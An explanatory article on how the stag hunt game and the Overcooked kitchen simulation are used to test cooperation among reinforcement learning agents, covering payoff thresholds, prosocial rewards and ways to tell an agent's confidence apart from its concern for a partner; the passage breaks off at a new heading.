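# Stag Hunt and Overcooked as Tests of Cooperation in Reinforcement Learning Agents

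## What are the stag hunt and Overcooked, and what do they measure?

The stag hunt is a game in which two players choose separately between a risky option, which pays well only if both take it, and a safe option, which pays less but does not depend on the other player's help. Overcooked is a simulated kitchen in which two players cook and deliver soups for a shared score. Researchers use both to test whether software agents that learn by trial and error cooperate with one another and with people. The stag hunt came to the field from philosophy and economics, and in its basic form each player makes a single decision. Overcooked began as a commercial video game, and a round of the research version takes several hundred small moves, mostly steps across the kitchen. The stag hunt is hard because neither player can be sure the other will take the risk. In Overcooked, neither player gains by letting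 the other down, and the difficulty is in coordinating their movements.

### Learning agents and their partners

In reinforcement learning, an agent at each step observes the current state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The task's designer fixes the formula for the reward in advance. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each situation. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a mapping from states to probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, usually counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones.

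A second agent complicates this because it is part of the first agent's environment and keeps changing as it learns. The designer must also decide what reward each agent receives. Du and colleagues distinguish three kinds of setting. In cooperative settings, all agents receive the same reward. In competitive settings, one agent's gain is another's loss. In mixed-motive settings, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Overcooked is cooperative, and game theorists call it a common-payoff game because the players' interests cannot conflict. The stag hunt is mixed-motive because each player receives a separate payoff, although both players rank the same outcome highest.

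The simplest way to train two players is self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. Programs for chess, Go and poker reached superhuman strength this way. Self-play has a weakness in cooperative games, which *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever, without consulting each other, and earn one point if they pull the same one. An agent trained by self-play settles on one lever, say the fourth, and from then on scores a point every time with its copy. An agent from another training run settles on the seventh. When these two agents are paired, they pull different levers and earn nothing.

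The choice of lever is a convention, an arbitrary way of doing things that works only if both partners follow it. Two strangers without a convention can do no better than pull at random and match one time in ten. If one of the ten levers is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, strangers can do much better, because it is the only lever that stands out and both can choose it without having talked. Self-play leads agents away from this solution, because an agent training with a copy of itself can learn to match on one of the other nine levers, which are worth more. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a similar problem in traffic, where robots that learn in self-play to avoid each other by swerving left or right crash half the time when they meet robots from other training runs.

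In cross-play, the experimenter pairs agents from separate training runs and records how well they do together. This tests zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a new partner without any practice together. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) treats cross-play as a cheap substitute for tests with people. If agents from two runs of the same training method cannot work together, they are unlikely to work well with a person they have never met. Agents that do work together may still fail with people, since agents that share a training method may also share habits that people lack.

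### The stag hunt

In the *Discourse on Inequality*, Rousseau imagines early humans who understand mutual commitments only as far as their immediate interests are involved. A group sets out to catch a deer, and each man knows he must stay at his post. Then a hare runs past one of them, and he chases it without scruple. Once he has caught it, he cares little that his companions have lost the deer.

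Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, points out that this story leaves much open, including what a hare is worth next to a share of the deer and whether the hunt would succeed even if no one deserted. The game fills these gaps with assumptions, usually that there are two hunters, that they choose at the same time, and that a lone hunter never catches the stag. Rousseau's hunter deserts because he does not look ahead, but a player in the game may take the hare after thinking it through and concluding that the partner is too likely to do the same. Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where if one stops, the other wastes his effort.

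Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use four letters for the payoffs. Their safe action, "forage", corresponds to taking the hare. In each cell below, the first entry is the payoff of the player who chooses the row, and the second is the partner's.

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| Player hunts | h, h | g, c |
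| Player forages | c, g | m, m |

The payoff is h for hunting together, c for foraging while the partner hunts, m for foraging when both forage, and g for hunting alone. The game is a stag hunt if h > c ≥ m > g. The condition c ≥ m allows a forager to do slightly better when the partner hunts, for instance because nobody else is then chasing the hares. In many versions c and m are equal, so the safe payoff from foraging does not depend on the partner.

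A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. Joint hunting is an equilibrium because a player who switched to foraging would get c, which is less than h. Joint foraging is also an equilibrium because a player who switched to hunting would get g, which is less than m. If one player hunts and the other forages, either could gain by switching to match the other, so these outcomes are not equilibria. Joint hunting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning that it gives each player a higher payoff than joint foraging does.

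That both players prefer joint hunting does not settle what either should do. Let p be the probability that the partner hunts. Hunting then has an expected payoff of ph + (1 − p)g, and foraging has an expected payoff of pc + (1 − p)m. Hunting is the better choice when

p(h − c) > (1 − p)(m − g).

The left side is the advantage of hunting if the partner hunts, weighted by how likely that is. The right side is the loss from hunting alone, weighted in the same way. Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the threshold belief, the lowest probability at which hunting is worth the risk:

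p* = (m − g) / ((h − c) + (m − g)).

Peysakhovich and Lerer set h = 2 and c = m = 1 in their basic experiments and varied g. With g = 0, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2, so a player should hunt if the partner is more likely than not to hunt. With g = −4, which might represent a stag goring a lone hunter, the threshold rises to 5/(1 + 5), or 5/6. The payoffs for a successful hunt and for foraging are unchanged, but the penalty for hunting alone is larger, so a player who puts the chance of the partner hunting at 80% should now forage.

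The threshold also determines which outcome is risk-dominant, meaning the stable outcome a player prefers when the partner is equally likely to hunt the stag or take the hare. If p* is above 1/2, taking the hare is the better choice at those odds, so the hare outcome is risk-dominant. If p* is below 1/2, joint hunting is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and the tension between reward and safety largely disappears. In the example above, setting g = 0.5 has this effect because it lowers p* to 1/3. Skyrms uses payoffs of 4 for a joint hunt, 3 for a hare and 0 for hunting alone, which give a threshold of 3/4 and make the hare outcome risk-dominant.

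Some papers are careless on this point. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes the hare outcome as risk-dominant without any condition on the payoffs, and a footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer's paper swaps the two labels. It is therefore worth computing p* from an experiment's payoffs before drawing conclusions from its result. Two studies may both report on "the stag hunt" even though hunting stag was sensible in one when the partner was only 50% likely to join, and required near-certainty in the other.

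In another equilibrium, each player hunts with probability exactly p*, which leaves the other indifferent between the two actions. Peysakhovich and Lerer set it aside as extremely unstable, since a player who believes the other's probability of hunting is even slightly above or below p* will prefer one action.

In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, c is larger than h, so defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, and two people who cooperate are each, in Skyrms's phrase, "choosing less rather than more". In a stag hunt, nobody gains by deserting a partner who hunts the stag, and the reason to desert is doubt about whether the partner will do so.

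Experimenters score the stag hunt mainly by how often agents choose the stag or by the payoff they earn. The first measure is either the share of stag choices or an agent's learned probability of hunting the stag. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) reports results in this form, with 1 for a player who always hunts the stag and 0 for one who always takes the hare. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports payoffs for a version that runs over many steps, in which the team earns close to 60 when the agents settle on the stag and close to 20 when they settle on the hare. Peysakhovich and Lerer also report payoffs for their larger versions, where two agents move around a five-by-five grid and must step on the stag at the same moment to catch it.

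These measures can diverge. If one player always hunts and the other always forages, half of all choices are stag choices, but they never catch a stag and the hunter earns g every time. The share of stag choices describes how each player tends to act, while the payoff also depends on whether their tendencies match. Payoff is therefore harder to interpret on its own, especially in experiments that change the reward, as when Peysakhovich and Lerer train an agent partly on its partner's payoff.

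### Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the research version of Overcooked, called Overcooked-AI, because they found no existing environment designed to make coordination difficult (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, 2019). It reduces the video game to onions, dishes and soups. The kitchen is a small grid of floor tiles and counters, with at least one pot, a serving area, and dispensers that never run out of onions or dishes. Both players can see the whole kitchen.

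To make a soup, the players put three onions in a pot and leave them to cook for 20 timesteps. One of them then fetches a dish, fills it from the pot and carries it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, regardless of who did the work. At every timestep each player takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay still, or "interact". The effect of "interact" depends on the tile in front of the player, so the same action picks up an onion at a dispenser and drops it at a pot. A soup takes at least nine interactions, plus the walking between them. The players can do much of this work in parallel, since one can fetch a dish while the other starts filling a second pot.

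A standard test game lasts 400 timesteps, and the score is the total reward, which comes only from delivered soups at 20 points each. Agents that Gessler and colleagues trained in self-play averaged between 163 and 278 points when paired with copies of themselves, or about eight to fourteen soups, depending on the kitchen. Deliveries are rare at the start of training, when agents move more or less at random, so Carroll and colleagues gave small extra rewards for useful intermediate acts, such as putting an onion in a pot, and reduced these to zero as training went on.

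Five kitchen maps, called layouts, have become standard. Carroll and colleagues designed most of them around the difficulty of coordinating either movement, where players get in each other's way, or strategy, where they must divide the work sensibly.

Cramped Room is a single small space where everything is within easy reach. Either player can carry out every step of the recipe, and the main problem is that they keep bumping into each other. In Coordination Ring, the players travel along a loop between the bottom left and top right corners, and they meet head on if one goes clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Neither direction is better, so choosing one is like choosing among identical levers.

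In Asymmetric Advantages, one player is better placed to load the pots and the other to deliver the soups. Players do well if each takes the job that suits their position, which requires some judgement about what the partner will do. Forced Coordination puts a counter between the players, with the onions and dishes on one side and the pots and serving area on the other. The players can't collide, but neither can serve a soup alone because the onions and dishes have to be passed across the counter. Counter Circuit is a loop around a long central counter. Players can carry onions around the loop, but passing them across the counter is faster. However, a player who places an onion on the counter gains nothing unless the partner picks it up.

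A score is hard to interpret unless the partner is specified, because results can vary greatly between partners. An agent may play with a copy of itself, an agent from another training run, a person, or a human proxy, which is a model trained to imitate recorded human play. In the original study, agents trained through self-play did well with their copies and much worse with human partners. Researchers still use the five layouts for such comparisons. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports cross-play and human-proxy scores for each layout, and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes games with 40 human participants. The latter also reports collisions per delivery and participants' ratings of how fluent the coordination felt, which give some information about how a pair reached its score.

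Raw Overcooked scores are comparable only within one version of the game. *VS-Bench* (2025) uses games of 50 timesteps and a cooking time of 5, so even perfect play would score lower than an ordinary 400-step game. *NestRL* (2026) replaces the single onion soup recipe with several recipes, and the players must agree on which to make as they play. In *DuoCook* (2026), one model controls both cooks, so the test doesn't involve an independent partner.

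### Three things called cooperation

Both tests are meant to measure cooperation, but the word can mean at least three things, namely choosing compatible actions, working jointly on something, or giving something up for another's benefit. Authors disagree about which of these to call cooperation. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) uses "coordination" for deciding who does what and in which order, and reserves "cooperation" for putting a common goal ahead of one's own interests. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) counts any action that supports a collective outcome as cooperation, without assuming anything about motives.

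Choosing compatible actions is the least demanding of the three. Two drivers who both keep to the left do this, as do two agents that pull the same lever. The drivers don't need to help each other or even wish each other well. In the stag hunt, actions are compatible when they match, whether both players hunt the stag or both take the hare. In Overcooked, choosing compatible actions means staying out of the partner's way and not fetching a second dish when one is enough.

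*Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on groups of human-shaped robots, distinguishes collaboration from coordination by whether one participant could still complete its own part if the other were removed. If it couldn't, as when two robots lift a load together, the two are collaborating; otherwise they are only coordinating. By this test, catching the stag is always collaboration, because the rules make it impossible alone. In Overcooked, the answer depends on the layout. Removing a player from Forced Coordination stops soup production. In Cramped Room, the remaining player can carry on more slowly, and Carroll and colleagues estimated that one person working alone there could earn roughly 220 points in a long game of about 1,200 timesteps. Two players in that room may therefore be only coordinating, each making separate soups for a shared score.

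Sacrificing something to help another agent is a different behavior, and neither test captures it well. *The Energy Society* (2026) simulates agents that need energy to stay active and can donate it to others. Under a shared objective, some gave away so much that they became inefficient or shut down. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) instead examines agents that lose nothing by sharing information, so self-interest cannot explain a refusal to help.

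A stag hunter takes a risk, which is easily confused with making a sacrifice. If the partner also hunts, the hunter gives up nothing, since h is greater than c. If the partner forages, the hunter loses out, but the partner gains only the difference between c and m, which is zero in the worked example above. In Overcooked, one player cannot lose reward alone because both receive the same reward, even if one fetches every onion while the other stands in a corner. A person might well resent that division of labour, but the scoring has no term for effort.

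## When do learning agents come to hunt the stag?

Two agents that learn separately, each from its own reward, tend to settle on the hare if hunting the stag alone carries a penalty. The problem starts early in training, when both agents act more or less at random and an agent that hunts the stag is often alone.

### Why separate learners drift to the hare

*Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with a severe penalty for hunting alone. Each player gets 4 if both hunt (h), −10 for hunting alone (g), 3 for taking the hare while the partner hunts (c), and 1 if both take the hare (m). The threshold belief p* is therefore 11/(1 + 11), or 11/12.

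Suppose each agent starts by hunting half the time. Hunting then pays 4 or −10 with equal probability, an average of −3, while taking the hare pays 3 or 1, an average of 2. Both agents therefore learn to hunt less often, which makes hunting even worse for the other. When each hunts only 40% of the time, the gap between the two averages grows from 5 points to 6.2.

Most experiments on this problem use policy gradient methods, which change a policy in small steps in whichever direction raises its expected reward. If the partner hunts with probability q, a small increase in an agent's own probability of hunting changes its expected payoff at the rate

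q(h − c) − (1 − q)(m − g) = 12q − 11.

This is positive only if q is above 11/12. Below that value, every step makes hunting less likely.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on where the agents start. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. If each agent's initial probability of hunting the stag is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, there is a 121/144 chance that both start below 11/12, and such pairs always end up hunting hare. Tang and colleagues use this to prove that the chance of reaching the stag is at most 23/144, or about 16%.

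The true figure is much lower, because most pairs with one agent above the threshold also fail. Each agent's probability of hunting the stag changes at a rate proportional to the distance of the other's probability from 11/12. If both agents take steps of equal size along the exact gradient, they learn to hunt the stag only when their starting probabilities add up to more than 22/12, which happens in one start out of 72.

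Experiments show the same dependence on the penalty. Tang and colleagues kept the other three payoffs and set g to −5, −20, −50 and −100, training ten pairs at each value with proximal policy optimization, a policy gradient method. The pairs rarely reached the stag, and less often as the penalty grew. Also in 2021, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, trained 1,024 pairs at each of three penalties, using a neural network to estimate the value of each action. When p* was 3/4, 25.4% of pairs ended at the stag. The share fell to 8.6% at 7/8 and to zero at 11/12.

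Peysakhovich and Lerer described the process in terms of beliefs in 2017. Each agent starts with some belief about how likely its partner is to hunt the stag, makes the best choice given that belief, and updates it after seeing what the partner did. If both beliefs start above p*, both agents hunt the stag, which raises both beliefs further. If both start below p*, both agents choose the hare, and their beliefs fall. When one belief is above p* and the other below, the result depends on how fast each agent learns. The penalty for hunting the stag alone largely determines which outcome a pair settles on, even though neither agent incurs it once they have settled.

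### Rewarding an agent for its partner's payoff

Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed to change the agent's reward and leave the game as it is. A prosocial agent trains on

(1 − α) × own payoff + α × partner's payoff,

where α is the prosocial weight. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 0.5 counts both payoffs equally, and one with α = 1 ignores its own. The table works this out for h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −4.

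| Outcome | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Agent's training reward at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent hunts alone | −4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Partner hunts alone | 1 | −4 | −1.5 |
| Both take the hare | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Prosociality changes an agent's reward only when the two players choose differently, and it makes hunting more attractive. An agent that hunts alone loses less, because its partner's safe payoff counts towards its own reward. If it deserts a hunter instead, it is also penalised for its partner's loss.

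To find the new threshold, let p again be the probability that the partner hunts. Hunting is at least as good as taking the hare if

ph + (1 − p)[(1 − α)g + αc] ≥ p[(1 − α)c + αg] + (1 − p)m.

Collecting the terms in p gives

p*(α) = (m − (1 − α)g − αc) / (h + m − c − g).

In the example, a selfish agent should hunt only if the probability that its partner will hunt is above 5/6, as before. At α = 0.5 the threshold is (1 + 2 − 0.5)/6, or 5/12, so a prosocial agent should hunt even if its partner chooses by tossing a coin. With the payoffs that Tang and colleagues use, the same change in α lowers the threshold from 11/12 to 3/8.

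Theorem 1 in Peysakhovich and Lerer's paper has two parts. First, the basin of attraction of joint hunting grows as either player's α rises, because p* falls as α rises. Second, if even one agent's α reaches a certain level, joint hunting becomes the only outcome that learning can reach from a mixed start. At that level, (m − g)/(c − g), the agent's threshold p*(α) is zero, so it hunts whatever it expects its partner to do, and the partner learns that hunting gives the higher payoff.

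In the example, this guarantee requires a level of 5/5, or 1, which means an agent with no concern for its own payoff. The required level is 1 whenever c = m, because a lone hunter then does its partner no good, and an agent that gives any weight to its own payoff has no reason to hunt alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer advise against values of α near 1, because in games that are only partly stag hunts such an agent may lower its own payoff without raising the total. Their experiments use 0 and 0.5. At 0.5 the stag's basin is larger than at 0, but some pairs can still end up hunting hare.

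Suppose both agents start with a belief of 1/2 that the other will hunt, and only one is prosocial, with α = 0.5. The prosocial agent hunts because 1/2 is above its threshold of 5/12, while its selfish partner takes the hare because 1/2 is below its threshold of 5/6. After each sees the other's choice, the selfish agent's belief rises and the prosocial agent's falls. If the two beliefs move at the same speed, the prosocial agent stops hunting first, since its belief is only 1/12 above its threshold while its partner's is 1/3 below. With g = 0, the thresholds are 1/4 for the prosocial agent and 1/2 for the selfish one, so a selfish partner that starts just below 1/2 will begin to hunt almost at once.

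In the two-player experiments, Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of agents by policy gradient and varied g. Selfish pairs did badly when the penalty was large. Pairs with one prosocial agent reached the stag more often and did almost as well as pairs with two. This is the paper's main practical result, since a designer often controls only one agent. A designer who cares only about that agent's payoff may still do better by also rewarding it for its partner's payoff.

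That advice assumes the partner is also learning. If the partner will never learn to hunt, a selfish agent does better. In a prisoner's dilemma, a partner can exploit a prosocial agent. When an agent has little influence on its partner's payoff, prosocial rewards also vary more from round to round, which can slow learning.

The effect of a single prosocial agent also depends on who plays with whom. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a network, where each chose one action and played it against all its neighbours. In a star, where four agents connect only to a fifth in the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt. The outer agents have no other partner, so they can hunt safely if the central agent reliably hunts. When every agent played with every other, a single prosocial agent had little effect, because it was only one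 of each other agent's four partners.

They also tried a weak-link game, in which each of five players chooses an effort from 0 to 5. Each player receives a multiple of the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. Any effort level is stable if everyone chooses it, and the highest level gives everyone the largest reward. Groups coordinated poorly on the highest level even when all five agents were prosocial and the multiplier was large. Random early play especially discourages high effort in this game, because the lowest of five random choices is 0 or 1 about 87% of the time, and any effort above the lowest is wasted.

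*Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward when its partner earns less than the agent thinks the partner expected. The paper tests this on a four-by-four grid with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, where p* is 2/3. Ordinary learners failed to cooperate even when they started next to the stag, while agents with the penalty learned to hunt it from both starting positions tested. The method needs more information than a prosocial reward, because after each round the agents learn whether their partner's policy was cooperative.

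These results show that a designer can get agents to hunt the stag by choosing the reward, so an agent's choice of stag may be weak evidence of its motives unless we know how it was trained.

### Learning to catch a moving stag

In the two-choice game, an agent can try hunting the stag by selecting that action. On a grid, it must first learn to reach the stag at the same time as its partner, and a pair that never does this cannot learn how much reward a joint hunt brings.

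Peysakhovich and Lerer built three games on a five-by-five grid to study this. In the Markov Stag Hunt, a plant gives 1 point to whichever agent steps on it, and the stag gives 5 points to each agent if they step on it together. An agent that meets the stag alone loses points. The stag moves towards the nearest agent but can't catch one that keeps moving away.

In Harvest, a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, while a mature plant gives both agents 2 points, whoever picks it. Waiting earns the most if both agents wait, but a partner may pick the plant early. In Escalation, the agents earn a point each time they step together onto a lit square, and then a neighbouring square lights up. If one agent breaks off, the other loses points, and the loss grows with the length of the streak. The agents can therefore settle on a streak of any length, and each further step together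 adds the same reward but risks a larger penalty.

Higher penalties led to less coordination in all three games, and prosocial rewards generally led to more. The same pattern appeared in a version of Escalation based on the video game Pong, which the agents learned from raw images. In both versions, payoffs changed gradually with the penalty and with α, as expected in a game with many intermediate outcomes.

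One prosocial agent helped in Harvest but made little difference in the Markov Stag Hunt. Agents that wander at random in Harvest will sometimes pick mature plants, and if one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. In the Markov Stag Hunt, the stag chases the nearest agent, and that agent is likely to step on it while the partner is elsewhere, so even a prosocial agent learns to keep away. Two prosocial agents did better, because each also had a reason to protect the other from meeting the stag alone.

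Agents can fail to learn to hunt the stag for reasons that have little to do with their beliefs about their partner. The clearest case is a version of the game in which the stag runs away. Agents never learned to hunt it because they hardly ever stepped on it together by chance.

*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) gives stronger evidence for this explanation. Its game also uses a five-by-five grid, but each agent gains 25 when they catch the stag, while an agent gains 2 for a plant and loses only 1 for meeting the stag alone. In the two-choice game with these payoffs, p* would be 3/26, so a player should hunt if the partner has more than about a 12% chance of joining. The study's eight variants differ in whether the agents start in fixed or random positions, whether the stag does, and whether the stag chases the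 nearest agent or moves at random.

Agents learned to hunt at least part of the time in all four variants with a chasing stag. In three of the four variants with a randomly moving stag, they ended up collecting almost only plants, for a combined reward of about 4, whereas two successful hunters would have earned 50. Tuning the learning settings and training for twelve times as long did not improve the result.

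They call this outcome risk-dominant, but under their payoffs the stag is the risk-dominant choice. Another of their experiments makes doubt about the partner an even less likely cause. They trained a single policy to control both agents and maximize the combined reward, so there was no separate partner to distrust. It did just as badly in the same three variants.

Agents could learn to hunt in these variants if they got past the early stage. Yasir and colleagues first removed the reward for plants and penalized each step slightly, so that hunting was the only way to earn anything. After 500 rounds of training they restored the original rewards, and the agents then earned far more than they could have from plants alone. They then paired these hunters with one another and with agents that had learned to gather plants. The average rewards from these pairings gave a p* between about 0.10 and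 0.19, so the hunting policies were well worth using once the agents had learned them.

An agent that fails to hunt on a grid may have learned that hunting is too risky with its present partner, or it may never have learned how to hunt. Lowering the penalty for hunting the stag alone addresses the first problem but may do nothing about the second.

### Other ways to reach the stag

Tang and colleagues address both causes by changing the game during training. Their method, reward randomization, trains several pairs of agents, each on a version of the game with randomly drawn payoffs. It then tests the pairs under the original payoffs, keeps the best and, if necessary, trains it further. Hunting is easy to learn in some of the random versions, and a pair that learned it there can keep hunting together in the original game, where joint hunting is also stable.

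For the two-choice game, they prove that N random draws produce a pair that hunts the stag with probability at least 1 − 0.6^N. Ten draws therefore succeed more than 99% of the time, however severe the original penalty is. Ten ordinary attempts at the game with a threshold of 11/12 would produce such a pair about 13% of the time, given the one-in-72 chance above.

In a grid game much like the Markov Stag Hunt, with a monster in place of the stag, the method consistently found better policies than six alternatives. These included a reward shared equally between the agents and several methods that encourage agents to explore. In the best solution, the agents first met and then walked towards the monster side by side. In a less efficient one, they stood together on one square and waited for the monster to come. The method's practical use is limited because it requires control over both agents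 and over the rewards in training.

Wang and colleagues keep each agent's reward selfish but let it give its partner 10 points from its own reward, in addition to hunting the stag or taking the hare. Giving always lowers the giver's payoff in a single round, so selfish agents learn to stop, and the game's stable outcomes stay the same. Gifts still affected which outcome the agents reached. At a threshold of 11/12, the share of pairs that ended up hunting the stag rose from zero to 19.0%, and at 7/8 it rose from 8.6% to 21.4%. At 3/4 it fell slightly, from 25.4% to 22.0%, perhaps because the extra actions made the game harder to explore.

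The paper's explanation is that a gift reduces the partner's risk. This is incomplete for a game where both players choose at the same time, because the partner receives the gift whether it hunts or takes the hare. The difference in payoff between those two choices, and therefore p*, is unchanged. The benefit must come from how gifts affect learning. The benefit was smaller in larger groups. At the 7/8 threshold, gifts raised the share of successful groups from 7.8% to 12.1% with three players, and from 5.1% to 7.4% with four.

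Slower learning can also make agents more likely to hunt the stag. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) simulates two agents that do not know the payoffs and become more likely to repeat an action the more it has earned them so far. In the main setting, a joint hunt yields 4, a hare always yields 1, and hunting the stag alone yields nothing. The fastest learners ended up hunting the stag in about half of the runs, while agents that learned at a tenth of that speed did so in about 90%.

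Under this rule, taking the hare always makes an agent more likely to take it again, but hunting the stag becomes more likely only after both agents hunt together. Two agents that choose at random hunt together in only a quarter of rounds, so a fast learner may commit to the hare before it has any evidence about the stag. Slow learners keep trying both actions for longer. Occasional mistakes had a similar effect on fast learners, and helped most when agents took the opposite of their intended action 20% to 30% of the time.

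These payoffs give a threshold of 1/4, however, so the stag was the better choice even against a partner who chose at random. The fast learners missed the option that had both the higher payoff and, by this measure, the lower risk. Slow or careless learning may not help where hunting alone is dangerous. A partner that errs 20% of the time hunts at most 80% of the time, and with the payoffs that Tang and colleagues use, the hare is then the better choice.

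### Unreliable partners

Most of this work treats hunting the stag as the goal. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* also examines what happens after training if the partner stops behaving as expected. Its agents move around a nine-by-nine grid for 75 steps, picking up stags in the corners or hares near their starting points. When two agents that are each carrying an animal interact, an agent with a hare receives 2, and an agent with a stag receives 4 if the other also has a stag and 0 if it has a hare.

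With these payoffs p* is 1/2, so a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare should be indifferent, although the paper calls the hare outcome risk-dominant. The layout of the grid may still favour hunting hares, because they take less time to fetch.

The agents in this study differ in how averse they are to risk. A risk-averse agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes when it compares actions. The paper's standard example replaces the average payoff with a formula based on the average of e^(−τ × payoff), where a larger τ means more aversion to risk. For a single meeting with payoffs of 4, 2 and 0, this raises the threshold to

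p*(τ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2τ)).

The threshold is 1/2 when τ is close to zero and about 0.88 when τ is 1. Risk aversion therefore raises the certainty an agent needs before it hunts, while a prosocial reward lowers it.

In training, the less risk-averse agents settled on hunting stags and the more risk-averse ones on hunting hares. The experimenters then made the partner unreliable by replacing some of its actions with a fixed one, such as a move in one set direction. Hare hunters kept most of their return at every level of disruption, while stag hunters' return fell sharply.

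The study divides each pair's return by what the same pair earned without disruption, so a higher relative score does not mean that the hare agents earned more. Without disruption, the stag hunters earned about 60 points and the hare agents about 20. The stag hunters would have to lose two thirds of their return before they did worse than a pair of hare agents that lost nothing. The experiment used only one random seed for training, so the exact point at which one kind of agent overtakes the other could easily differ in another run.

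An agent can learn to adapt its choice to its partner. In their monster game, Tang and colleagues trained an agent with varied partners without telling it which one it had met, so it had to judge from the partner's behaviour. They then tested it with partners it had not trained with. With one that tried to hunt with it, the agent took part in about 21 joint catches per game and ate about 3 apples, the safe food in this version. With one that only ate apples, it took part in fewer than 3 joint catches and ate nearly 14 apples. An agent can adapt like this only if the game lasts long enough for it to watch its partner first, which the single-decision stag hunt does not allow.

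## What does a cooperative choice show about the agent that makes it?

Hunting the stag does not by itself show that an agent cares about its partner, because an agent that cares only about its own payoff will also hunt the stag if it is confident enough that its partner will. Nguyen and colleagues call hunting the stag "a cooperative policy". This is a fair description of the result, but it does not explain why either player hunts the stag.

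In *Preferences for efficiency, rather than preferences for morality, drive cooperation*, Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos (2020) describe cooperation in the stag hunt as risky but not costly. Long (2019), in *Escaping the State of Nature*, says the only reason to defect is fear that the partner won't cooperate. A self-interested agent will therefore hunt the stag if it expects its partner to do the same.

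### Three agents that hunt

Suppose again that h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −4, so that a selfish agent's threshold belief is 5/6. Three agents play this game, and all of them hunt.

Agent A is selfish and believes its partner will hunt with probability 0.9. Hunting gives it an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4, and the hare gives it 1.

Agent B counts both players' payoffs equally (α = 0.5) and thinks its partner is equally likely to hunt or take the hare. It hunts because the 1/2 chance it gives its partner of hunting is above its threshold of 5/12, calculated with the formula for prosocial agents given earlier.

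Agent C has a fixed policy of hunting. It has no belief about its partner and gives no weight to anyone's payoff.

All three agents make the same choice in a single round of the original game. The table shows what each agent does when the experimenter changes one thing about that game.

| Change to the game | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hunts | Hunts | Hunts |
| Hunting alone pays −9 instead of −4 | Takes the hare | Hunts | Hunts |
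| Partner always takes the hare | Stops hunting | Stops hunting | Hunts |
| Partner receives no payoff | Hunts | Takes the hare | Hunts |

Lowering g to −9 raises A's threshold to 10/11, or about 0.909, which is just above its belief of 0.9. B's threshold rises to 5/11, which is still below 0.5. A selfish agent with a belief of 0.95 would also keep hunting under the larger penalty, so continuing to hunt doesn't show that an agent cares about its partner.

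A larger penalty does not solve this. Whenever c = m, the threshold for a prosocial agent simplifies to (1 − α)p*, where p* is the threshold for a selfish one. The agent therefore hunts if

p / (1 − α) > p*.

The penalty affects only the right side. On the left, a high belief and a high prosocial weight have the same effect, so we can't distinguish them by changing the penalty. The left side is 0.9 for A and 0.5/0.5, or 1, for B. B therefore behaves exactly like a selfish agent that is certain its partner will hunt, however large the penalty. At even odds, B is as likely to be left alone with the stag if it hunts as it is to leave its partner alone with the stag if it doesn't. B minds both outcomes equally, so the penalty cancels out.

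The experimenter must know what the agent believes to separate confidence from concern in this way. One way to do this is to have the agent play many rounds with a partner that hunts 60% of the time, until its belief that the partner will hunt settles near 0.6. With g = −4, a selfish agent should then take the hare, because 0.6 is below 5/6, while an agent with α = 0.5 should hunt.

Pairing each agent with a partner who always takes the hare distinguishes C from A and B, which stop hunting the stag once they think their partner is unlikely enough to join them. Stopping doesn't show that B no longer cares about its partner, since hunting alone would lose B 5 points without helping the partner. C would hunt whatever its partner did, so its persistence doesn't show loyalty.

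Removing the partner's payoff distinguishes B from A and C. If the partner chooses as before but receives nothing, B has only its own payoff to consider, so its threshold returns to 5/6 and it takes the hare. A and C have no reason to change their choices.

These tests work only if the agent can detect the change. Many reinforcement learning agents have a policy that stays fixed after training, and in the simplest games they neither observe the payoffs nor remember earlier rounds. Such an agent will behave like C in every row of the table, even if it learned to hunt from a reward like A's or B's. The experimenter has to let the agent keep learning, or include the payoffs and the partner's past choices in its observations.

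### The same tests with people

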